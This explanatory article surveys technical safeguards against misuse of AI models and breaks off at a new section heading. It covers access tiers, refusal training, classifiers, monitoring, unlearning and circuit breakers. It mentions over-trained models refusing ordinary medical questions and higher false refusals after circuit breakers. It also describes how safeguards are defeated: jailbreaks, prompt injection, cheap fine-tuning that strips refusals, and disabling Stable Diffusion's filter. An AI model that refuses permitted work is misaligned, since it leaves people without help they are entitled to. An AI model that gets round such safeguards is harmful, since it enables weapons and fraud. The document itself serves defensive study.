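# Technical safeguards against the misuse of AI models: how they work and which need the developer's control

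## How technical safeguards sit between a user and a model

Technical safeguards against misuse are mechanisms that an AI developer builds into a model, or into the system that serves it, to make it harder for people to get harmful help. Developers use them in addition to deciding who may use a model and training it to decline harmful requests. The models concerned are mainly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions, write computer code and carry out tasks with software tools.

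### What a model consists of

A language model is a network of simple units arranged in layers. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During training, a program finds these weights by giving the model an example, measuring the error in its prediction and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples.

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It generates one token at a time, computing each from all the text so far. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. The model's weights are the same for every user and question, but its activations vary with what the text is about.

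*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with over 100 contributing experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model broad knowledge from across the internet, including knowledge of poisons. Developers then fine-tune the raw model, training it further on a much smaller set of data to turn it into a usable assistant. Fine-tuning costs little compared with pre-training, and anyone who has the weights, some data and moderate computing power can do it for their own purposes.

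So it matters who holds the weights. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and change. A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, and users send it requests through an app or a programming interface without receiving the weights. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model this way, and can inspect the customer's data first. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it, and whoever runs it can leave out any check that is not built into the weights.

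### Misuse, and why refusals are not enough

Misuse here means deliberately seeking a model's help with something harmful, such as fraud, blackmail or fake intimate images. The most elaborate safeguards concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and cyberattacks, where a single success could hurt a great many people.

Concern about biological misuse grew in 2025. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That year, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra precautions because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Experts disagree about how much this help would matter in practice. Some argue that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures would still stop most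 novices, and the studies that might settle the question are expensive and legally difficult to run. Developers report that attackers, some of them linked to states, have already used their models in cyberattacks.

Much of the knowledge involved is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Vaccine development depends on virology, and finding flaws in software is a skill used both by people who fix them and by people who break in. A developer who blocked whole subjects would lose many of the users the model helps most.

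A developer can control access to a model by asking for proof of identity, reserving the strongest models for vetted organisations, releasing a model to small groups first and closing the accounts of known criminals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of AI developers, describes tiers of access in which, for example, verified medical researchers might get a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. These measures all apply before the user's first question, so they give the developer some idea of who the user is but very little idea of what that user will ask later.

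Refusal training changes how the model answers harmful requests. The developer collects such requests, pairs them with suitable refusals and fine-tunes the model to give those refusals. Developers usually combine this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare alternative answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. In newer variants, an AI system supplies some of the ratings by applying a written set of principles.

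A model trained like this refuses most plain requests for, say, a nerve agent, but it still knows the chemistry. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between suppressing a capability and removing it, and counts refusal training and RLHF as suppression. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent, can bring the suppressed capability back out. Part of the difficulty is that a good refusal depends on context, which the user supplies. A question about toxins deserves a different answer in a pharmacology course than it does from someone with a grudge. People who hold the weights can more directly fine-tune the refusals away, sometimes with only dozens of examples, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Developers can't solve this simply by adding more refusal training, because models that have had too much of it start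 to decline ordinary medical questions.

Additional safeguards can be worth having even if they are not impenetrable. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument a hypothetical developer might make for releasing a dangerous model with safeguards, and measures the safeguards by how long an attacker needs to get past them. It assumes the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who is prepared to spend more than two weeks on the attempt. If getting past the safeguards takes such a person longer than the model's help would save, the model has added little to the danger. The argument does not extend to a well-funded team of specialists.

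### The path of one request

Suppose a doctoral student asks a hosted model why the virus she is growing in cell culture keeps dying out. Clymer and colleagues describe a route such a request might take, using components they expected leading developers to adopt.

The first safeguard is the identity check the user had to pass to open her account. It does little to stop a first offence, but it makes it hard for a user the developer has banned to return under another name.

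An input classifier then checks her question. A classifier is a model, often much smaller than the one it guards, that scores text for harmfulness. If the score is too high, the system rejects the request before it reaches the main model, and records the incident. Suppose the student's question passes because it describes ordinary laboratory trouble. The main model then receives it, but may still refuse to answer because of its training.

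If the model answers, an output classifier checks the question and the answer together before the student gets anything. It checks both because a list of temperatures and quantities can look harmless without the question. Some classifiers score an answer while the model is still writing it, so the system can cut it off partway.

Each incident goes into a log. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests is temporarily suspended, then warned and finally banned if the requests continue. If the record is bad enough, a person reads it and reports the user to the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum recommends searching logs for patterns that real-time checks miss, but acknowledges that this means keeping conversations that users may not want anyone to keep. Human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases better than current classifiers can, but they are slow, and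 they also have to read users' private conversations.

The hypothetical developer also uses new jailbreaks to improve its safeguards. It pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay, and retrains both the model and the classifiers on new ones every 24 hours.

Four families of technical safeguard act along this path, and two of them have done their work before the student types a word.

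- Filtering of training data takes place before the model exists: the developer removes dangerous texts so that the model never learns from them.
- Changes to the weights act inside the model itself, and include unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose particular knowledge or skills.
- Classifiers and probes act while the request is under way, a probe being a very small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of its text.
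- Monitoring acts afterwards and across many requests, on accounts, logs and the outputs that have left the system.

Siddiqui and colleagues group technical safeguards by whether they act on the data, the weights or the surrounding system. Data filters let some dangerous texts through, and a capable model may work out the missing information from harmless texts. The developer would then have to retrain the model, which is expensive. Unlearning, which changes the weights, can leave traces that later training revives. Checks in the surrounding system depend on classifiers that are sometimes wrong, and they delay every answer. They also protect only the copies of the model that run with them in place.

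### False alarms and misses

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system treats an exchange as harmful. A false positive is a harmless exchange that the system flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better classifier.

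The choice is awkward because harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless exchanges. Suppose a service handles 1 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it flags 9.5 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 54 is correct.

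The table sets this case beside two other thresholds for the same imaginary classifier. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Harmful exchanges caught | Harmless exchanges flagged | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 0.5% | 9.9 | about 5,000 | 1 in 506 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 9.5 | about 500 | 1 in 54 |
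| High | 80% | 0.005% | 8 | about 50 | 1 in 7 |

Adjusting the classifier's setting changes the number of false alarms far more than the number of correct flags, because harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones. The classifier would have to flag fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmless exchanges for half of its flags to be correct, while still catching the same share of harmful exchanges as it does at the middle setting.

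The classifier is still useful. About 1 in 100,000 of all exchanges is harmful, compared with 1 in 54 of those it flags, a rate nearly two thousand times higher. But most flagged exchanges are innocent, which should affect how the developer responds to a flag. Withholding one answer is a mild penalty, and a service can perhaps accept doing so in 500 innocent exchanges a day. Banning the user after every flag would penalize users for about 53 innocent exchanges for every harmful one. Sending all 510 flags to human reviewers, at five minutes each, would take more than 42 hours of reading a day, a full shift for at least five people. This is a good reason for the gradual escalation that Clymer and colleagues describe, where a ban follows only after repeated flags and a person reviews the worst cases.

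False alarms are also unevenly distributed. A rate of 0.05% means one wrong flag in 2,000 exchanges, and someone who uses a model to plan holidays may never see one. The student with the dying virus, like security engineers and toxicologists, works every day on topics close to those the safeguards block, so these users will get most of the wrong flags. The product can therefore be unusable for a small profession even when the average rate over all traffic looks negligible.

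### What several layers add, and when they do not

At the middle setting, one harmful exchange in 20 still gets through, and it may be the one that matters. Developers therefore stack safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, which is called defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues compare it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which each fail to prevent some infections but work much better together. They define it as a set of independent layers, and its effectiveness depends heavily on that independence.

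If three layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts and their failures are independent, 0.1% of attempts (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 1 in 1,000, get past all three. Independent here means that getting past one layer does not make an attempt more likely to get past the next.

The three layers stop fewer attempts if they share a blind spot. For example, each might still miss 10% of attempts overall, while 5% of attempts have some feature, perhaps an unfamiliar subject, that no layer can detect. Those attempts all pass, and the other 95% add only about 0.01% to the total, so the layers together miss about 5%, and 50 attempts in 1,000 succeed instead of 1. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would barely change that number, but one that also misses 10% and doesn't share the blind spot would reduce it to about 5. The value of a new safeguard therefore depends less on its own miss rate than on whether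 it misses different attempts from the existing safeguards.

Real layers fall between the two cases. Input and output classifiers trained on the same examples will probably miss many of the same things. A probe uses activations and an account ban uses a user's history, so their mistakes should overlap less with a text classifier's, though only testing can show how much less. Some attacks deliberately target the whole stack. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which attacks built to break each layer defeated several layers at once.

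The sums above are also too optimistic because they treat attempts as random draws. An attacker who finds the blind spot will keep using it, and nearly all of their attempts will then succeed, whatever the average is. Persistence helps even attackers who haven't found it. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 40%. In prompt injection, an attacker plants misleading instructions in a model's input. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that skilled attackers using this method got through about half the time in ten tries, which would correspond to roughly 7% per try if the tries were independent.

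On a hosted model those ten tries leave a record, so monitoring can end the series, which a better classifier would not do. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring this effect in hours. Red-teamers, people whom a developer pays to break its safeguards, attack the system but keep their accounts. Each time the system would have banned them, the developer adds to their total the time it would have taken to get round the identity check, which it measures in a separate test. The Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards both singly and in combination. Single tests show which component is weak, while combined tests can expose faults in how components interact, even when each works correctly alone.

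## 2020–2023: content filters, and what open weights do to them

In June 2020 OpenAI gave selected customers hosted access to its language model GPT-3. The company had published the weights of its previous model, GPT-2, in 2019. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering hosted access instead: selling access would pay for research, models of this size were too expensive for most organisations to run themselves, and the company could respond to misuse by adjusting or ending access.

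Most of the early controls focused on customers rather than text. OpenAI reviewed every application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its maker planned to deal with misuse. It cut off customers for harassment, spam, radicalisation and fake grassroots campaigns. After about two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, which it could not have learned from research alone.

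Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, named this arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022). He starts from the fact that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool they can use. Open release gives people both, while structured access lets them use the tool without getting the file. He argues that a developer cannot get the same control by publishing only some information about a model, because no amount of know-how is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole thing.

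Shevlane divides the developer's controls into use controls, which govern who may use a model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which keep the user from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. Use controls work only as long as the modification and reproduction controls do. At the time, OpenAI discouraged outside developers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, although one that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable. Open-ended chat has since become the usual way to use these models, so developers rely far more on automatic checks of the text itself.

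### Building a moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built such a check. OpenAI began by defining the categories the classifier would cover, which are sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The classifier also gives separate scores for three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats, and extremely graphic violence. The definitions exclude acceptable content on the same subjects, such as sex education or hate speech quoted in order to criticise it. No category covers hacking or making weapons, the dangers that later safeguards mainly target.

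The classifier is a small GPT model. The team replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with eight small networks that each produce one score, and then trained the model on texts that people had labelled.

Getting reliable labels took much of the effort. Annotators given vague instructions relied on their own judgment and labelled inconsistently, so the team met regularly to settle disputed cases and then rewrote the instructions. Accuracy was a poor way to check the annotators, because about 97% of a random sample was harmless and someone who marked everything harmless would have scored that. Instead, for each category, auditors rechecked ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model rated as probably harmful.

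Harmful texts were also hard to find. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, so annotators picking prompts at random would have had to read about 250,000 to find 100 examples. Markov and colleagues dealt with this through active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose what people label next. It works in a loop:

1. The classifier scores a large random batch of real traffic, with personal details masked.
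2. The team selects some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. People label the selection, and the team retrains the classifier on the enlarged dataset.

To measure the benefit of active learning, the team started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds, choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000 in each. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were harmful in some way, against 3.4% of those chosen at random. Active learning also raised the share of hateful threats 22-fold, from 0.03% to 0.67%, but that is still only about 13 examples in 2,000. Where real examples were still too scarce, the team used GPT-3 to write some.

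Early versions of the classifier rated the phrase "black women" on its own as hateful, and 69,000 constructed sentences reduced this bias without removing it. Only about 5% of the training texts were not in English. The classifier beat Perspective, an existing tool for screening online comments, on OpenAI's own test data, but mostly did worse on a set of comments whose labels were closer to Perspective's definitions. A filter's score under one set of rules is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform under another.

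OpenAI has since replaced this line of text classifiers with omni-moderation. It shut down the last versions in October 2025, according to *Deprecations*, its list of products being withdrawn. The method depended on hosting because active learning needs a steady supply of real traffic, which a developer has only while requests pass through its servers.

### Filtering DALL·E 2's training images

In 2022 OpenAI also used classifiers at a much earlier stage, to remove violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions collected to train its image generator, DALL·E 2. Staff wrote a specification for each category, gathered a few hundred examples of images that did and didn't fit it, and improved the classifiers with active learning. To reduce false positives, people labelled images that the classifier flagged at a very low threshold. To reduce false negatives, they searched the collection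 for images similar to those it had wrongly passed.

OpenAI then set the threshold to catch nearly everything, even though this meant many false positives. It reasoned that a developer can always train a model on more data later, but has great difficulty removing what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the data, most of which broke no rule. To test them, OpenAI trained GLIDE, an earlier image model, once on the full data and once on the filtered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic material when prompted for it.

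The filtered version also produced almost only images of men for the prompt "a ceo". The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%, perhaps because women appeared in sexualised contexts more often in the collection. OpenAI corrected most of this effect by giving more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had made rarer. An image four times as likely to come from the unfiltered collection as from the filtered one got four times the weight.

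OpenAI still monitored the images the finished model produced. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the system had flagged 0.05% of the first three million images (roughly 1,500), and that human reviewers had confirmed 30% of those (roughly 450) as violations that led to blocked accounts. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes an extended version of the same data filter for the next model. OpenAI withdrew both DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API on 12 May 2026.

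### Stable Diffusion's removable filter

In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model comparable in quality to DALL·E, so nobody can now withdraw it. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* made users responsible for legal and ethical use under the licence. The package had a safety classifier "included by default", but users could readily adjust its parameters.

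In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the public code to work out what this classifier did. A separate model turned each image Stable Diffusion made into a list of numbers representing its content. The filter compared that list with 17 stored lists, each standing for an unwanted concept, and blacked out the image if it came too close to any of them. Stability AI had not said what the concepts were, but Rando and colleagues recovered them and found that all 17 were sexual, so the filter did nothing about violence or gore. It also missed some nudity and blocked some harmless images. For example, it blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in swimwear, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden.

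A better classifier would have fixed these errors but not the larger weakness, which was that the filter ran as a separate step on the user's own computer after the image had been generated. ActuIA, a news site, noted that users could disable it. The model also leaked before its public release, and users of the anonymous forum 4chan generated nude images with it. Rando and colleagues point out that the filter was added to the package only three days before that release, so any copy that leaked earlier would have come without it.

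Rando and colleagues argued that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter. Stability AI moved in that direction in November 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2, whose training data left out nude images. Users protested, and according to The Decoder, the company's head, Emad Mostaque, replied that they could fine-tune such content back in. He also said that no critic had explained why anyone should publish a model trained on both explicit images and images of children. The change made the safeguard harder to undo, since a user now had to collect images and train the model instead of switching off a component.

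### Cheap fine-tuning and Llama Guard

Text models raised the same problem in 2023. Meta released Llama 2 in July with open weights and extensive refusal training. Besides the usual fine-tuning and RLHF, Meta instructed the model to be safe, generated answers, and then trained the model to give similar answers without the instruction (*Llama 2*, 2023).

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it on one graphics processor (GPU) for less than $200. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%, and the altered one refused 5 of them. Its scores on two tests of general ability did not fall. The researchers kept their altered model and training data private. They thought models of that generation posed limited danger, but expected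 later ones to pose much more.

*Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that removing the refusals from a model of roughly constant ability took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. It puts the original training of a 65-billion-parameter Llama model at more than 116 GPU-years, or about a million GPU-hours. On these figures, even in 2022, removing the refusals took a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the model.

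Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2 model to classify conversations. Meta released the weights in December so that other companies could use the model as a filter. The hosted moderation tools of the time applied a fixed policy and did not distinguish between users' requests and models' answers. Llama Guard checks the two separately. Its rules are part of its input, so a company can rewrite the categories in plain language without retraining the classifier.

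Meta's in-house red team labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses, using six categories of harm. Inan and colleagues compared classifiers by a measure that reaches 1 when every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one. For prompts in Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's tool 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's tool scored slightly higher, 0.856 to 0.847. The team then added a few examples of each category to Llama Guard's instructions, which raised its score to 0.872. Adapting a filter to new rules now took much less work than repeating what Markov and colleagues had done.

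Llama Guard included a category for illegal weapons, covering guns, explosives, and chemical and biological agents, but only 166 of the 13,997 prompts fell into it. Nearly all its training data was in English, and Inan and colleagues warned that planted instructions might mislead it. It was useful to a company that wanted a well-behaved product built on open weights, but someone who downloaded Llama 2 to misuse it had no reason to install Llama Guard.

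### Four powers that come with hosting

These cases differ less in the quality of the safeguards than in who runs the model. Whoever hosts a model has four powers over its users:

- It can run checks that users cannot remove, because the checks are on its own machines.
- It can see the traffic, and so learn what misuse looks like.
- It can change the safeguards after release, for every user at once.
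- It can exclude users.

OpenAI used all four between 2020 and 2022. Stability AI had none of them over people who ran their own copies of Stable Diffusion.

Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* (2023), written for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, lists the safeguards in use at the time. Besides the filters, refusal training, data filtering and monitoring already described, it includes system prompts and rejection sampling. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. In rejection sampling, the system generates several answers, scores them automatically and shows the user only the best. The table applies the test of the four powers to each safeguard.

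| Safeguard | Powers it relies on | What remains on a copy that someone else runs |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Irremovable checks; traffic and updates to stay current | A filter only if the new operator wants one |
| System prompts | Irremovable checks | Nothing, since the new operator writes the prompt |
| Rejection sampling | Irremovable checks | Nothing, unless the new operator repeats it |
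| Refusal training | None in order to work, but hosting stops users altering the weights | Refusals, until someone fine-tunes them away |
| Dataset filtering | None | Gaps in what the model learned, until someone trains the material back in |
| Monitoring-based restrictions | Sight of traffic; exclusion | Nothing |

Releasing a model's weights affects safeguards around the model differently from safeguards in the weights. Clifford notes that changing a few lines of code is often enough to disable filters, system prompts and rejection sampling on an open model. The effects of refusal training and data filtering remain in the released weights, so what matters is how hard they are to reverse. Reversing refusal training cost less than $200 in 2023, and the cost has fallen since. The difficulty of reversing data filtering depends on how hard the missing material is to find and teach to the model,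 which researchers had not yet measured for dangerous knowledge in text.

Hosting gives a developer these powers but does not guarantee that it uses them well. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's safeguards, and users jailbroke the model within 24 hours of its release, according to Clifford. But because OpenAI hosted the model, it could see those jailbreaks and patch them. It could also retire the model, and it scheduled the last of the original GPT-4 versions for shutdown in October 2026, whereas copies of Llama 2 will keep working as they did in 2023.

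### Fine-tuning interfaces, partners, local installation and theft

Some arrangements give the developer only part of this control. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model through the developer's interface change its behaviour without holding the weights. Shevlane expected developers to vet such changes one by one. OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and thousands of organisations went on to train hundreds of thousands of models, too many to review individually. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Qi and others, who used this interface to weaken a model's refusals with a tiny dataset and found that harmless training data could also weaken them by accident.

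Refusal training is therefore vulnerable even on a hosted model if customers can train it. The developer can still inspect the training data, filter the altered model's answers and close the account. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and will end new training jobs for existing customers on 6 January 2027. The software company Tessl links the decision to newer models that need less fine-tuning, so safety does not seem to be the reason.

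A business partner may also run the model. Three months after opening its interface, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products. All four powers still exist, but the partner may hold some of them. The partner may be the only one that sees the traffic, in which case the developer can update a filter or ban a user only as far as the contract allows. Unless the two companies share information, a person banned by one can move to the other. Shevlane thought third-party hosting would help university laboratories and small companies that cannot afford to build the infrastructure, and proposed a central service that would host many developers' models and decide who could use each one.

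The same reasoning applies to a company that offers a chatbot built on open weights. It has all four powers over its own customers, and Llama Guard was designed for such companies. But the company's safeguards protect only its own service, because anyone it turns away can download the model.

Installing a model on a customer's machines takes away more of the developer's control, but it is sometimes unavoidable, as in a self-driving car that cannot count on an internet connection. Shevlane describes several partial replacements for hosting. The developer can encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key, and keep that key in protected hardware. It can design the model so that any change to the weights ruins its performance. It can also issue a licence that expires, which restores some power to exclude users. None of these measures lets the developer see what people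 ask, and Shevlane calls the approach an uphill struggle because a determined customer has the machine and plenty of time.

Theft removes all four powers at once. A thief gets the refusal training along with the weights and can undo it as cheaply as Lermen and colleagues did. The classifiers and account records stay on the developer's servers, so they don't protect the stolen copy. A stolen model may have weaker safeguards than one released deliberately, because a developer that planned to host it had less reason to put safeguards in the weights. Shevlane also discusses copying without a break-in, where someone trains a new model on the old one's answers. A developer can limit this with request quotas, but only while it hosts the model.

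### The case for open release

Hosting gives the developer more control over misuse in every comparison above, but open release has other advantages. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that it lets outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission, lets many more people build on it, and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Stable Diffusion's filter supports the first point. Because the filter's code was public, Rando and colleagues could show that it ignored violence, whereas OpenAI had not disclosed which concepts DALL·E's filter blocked. Stability AI still makes this argument in *Stable Safety*, saying that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood".

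Seger and colleagues accept that openness had done more good than harm until then, but they doubt that the lessons of open-source software apply to very capable models. In ordinary software, someone who finds a flaw can often write a fix that everyone then installs. Flaws in AI models take longer to study and are harder to fix, and a person who wants to misuse a model has reason not to install the fix. They conclude that some future models will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and that developers should look for other ways to provide the same benefits, such as staged releases and deeper access for researchers and auditors.

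The objection about power is harder to answer. Shevlane replies that open release gives each person the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it, and that wide availability can help the strong most, as handcuffs mainly help the police. Both points are fair, but users would still have no protection against a host that makes bad or self-interested decisions. Shevlane concedes this by suggesting that governments or independent bodies should set the rules of access.

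In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that models had arguably not yet reached the most dangerous level of capability. By 2025, leading developers could no longer rule out that models had reached it for biological weapons. Open models have also stayed close behind. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that they trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. With a gap that short, even perfect safeguards on a hosted model would mainly delay the spread of a dangerous capability, unless the open models that follow have their own safeguards.

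No common standard requires them to. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can judge a model too dangerous to open while another publishes a similar one after minimal testing. Licences offer little protection, and Meta's models have allegedly been used for Chinese military purposes that their terms forbid. The European Union's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to focus on safeguards they can add beforehand.

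## 2024: attempts to build safeguards into the weights

Llama Guard did not protect the open models themselves, and Llama 2's refusals were cheap to remove. In 2024 researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and their collaborators published three methods meant to do better. All three alter the weights of a finished model, so anyone who copies the model also copies the safeguard, and no separate filter has to run. One method targets the model's knowledge of a subject, another targets the internal states that lead to harmful answers, and the third targets how the model responds to further training.

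### Unlearning with RMU

Unlearning began as a response to privacy law, and most early methods erased particular records or facts. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to erase whole areas of dangerous knowledge, and first needed a way to measure that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

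A public test of weapons knowledge could itself help someone build a weapon, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Experts removed anything they considered sensitive, including 122 biology questions that the team kept private. One model scored about the same on those 122 questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a good proxy for the sensitive ones. A low score probably means that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

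The unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes the model on two collections of text. For biology, the hazardous collection consists of research papers related to the test questions, though not the questions themselves. The ordinary collection comes from Wikipedia. RMU works as follows:

1. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and chooses one layer to work on.
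2. It picks a random direction u, which stays the same throughout, and multiplies it by a large number c.
3. On hazardous text, it adjusts the weights so that the layer's activations move towards c·u.
4. On ordinary text, it adjusts them so that the activations stay close to those of the frozen copy.

If a stands for the original model's activations and a′ for those of the model in training, the quantities to minimise are:

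- forget loss = ‖a′ − c·u‖², averaged over hazardous text
- retain loss = ‖a′ − a‖², averaged over ordinary text
- total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers, and α sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving everything else. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the aim as scrambling the activations on hazardous data. The later layers then have no useful information to process.

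In an earlier version of the method, Li and colleagues computed the target from the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice at [subject]" and "You are an expert at [subject]", instead of choosing it at random. That version reduced the biosecurity score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. RMU did about as well on Llama 3 8B in tests reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). The biosecurity score fell from 70.5% to 31.2%, and the score for general knowledge outside that field fell from 67.3% to 65.8%.

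The average loss is small, but the loss in subjects close to the removed knowledge is large. Li and colleagues found that their earlier version preserved college biology and computer science but greatly reduced scores in virology and computer security. The method uses Wikipedia text to preserve general knowledge, but this doesn't help it distinguish harmless virology from harmful virology. The student with the dying virus would get little help from such a model. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage.

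Unlearning also made jailbreaks harder. An automated search broke the refusals of the original Yi-34B, a larger open model, in fewer than 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and seven hours. The trial used only one question from each of two subjects and tested the earlier version of the method. People later recovered hazardous information from RMU models with handwritten jailbreaks.

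### Circuit breakers

Refusal training leaves in place the internal states that produce a harmful answer, and a jailbreak can still reach them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt those states instead in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. However a jailbreak works, it has to lead to a harmful answer, so a developer who can block the answer does not need to foresee the jailbreak.

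Their main technique, representation rerouting, resembles RMU. It also uses a frozen copy of the model and two collections of text, but pushes the activations away from their original direction instead of towards a random one. For a harmful text, the rerouting loss is:

- rerouting loss = max(0, cos(a, a′))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The rerouting loss reaches zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, and training then stops moving them further away. A retain loss, ‖a − a′‖, again keeps the activations close to their original values on ordinary text. Training starts with only the rerouting loss and gradually shifts until the two losses count equally.

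The choice of harmful training texts matters as much as the formula. A model with good refusals rarely enters a harmful state when it reads a harmful request, so there is little to reroute. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone, which puts the model in roughly the state it would be in after a successful jailbreak. They included refusals among the ordinary texts so that the model would keep refusing. The circuit breaker acts only if the model fails to refuse, and it makes the answer break off or become incoherent.

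Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on harmful requests, sent plainly and with nine kinds of attack that they had not used in training. On average, the share of requests that Llama 3 8B complied with fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and Mistral 7B's fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. A version of Mistral trained to resist one particular attack still complied with 31.7% and became noticeably worse at conversation, whereas circuit breakers barely changed either model's conversation scores. When the model could act through software tools, circuit breakers reduced harmful actions by more than 80%.

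However, false alarms increased. On a sample of ordinary conversations, the share that Llama 3 refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Protection also depended on the training examples. A model trained only on cybercrime examples gained less protection against other kinds of harm than one trained on a broader category. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to conversations with a single exchange.

Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against the same models after a few simple changes to one of the attacks. The attack requires direct access to the model's internals, which attackers have with an open-weight model but not with a hosted one. Schwinn accepts that the result may not carry over to more realistic settings. Circuit breakers also failed to withstand fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues found that, after five different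 fine-tuning attacks, the Llama 3 model with circuit breakers complied with 84.8% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the same model with only its original refusals.

### Training against a simulated attacker

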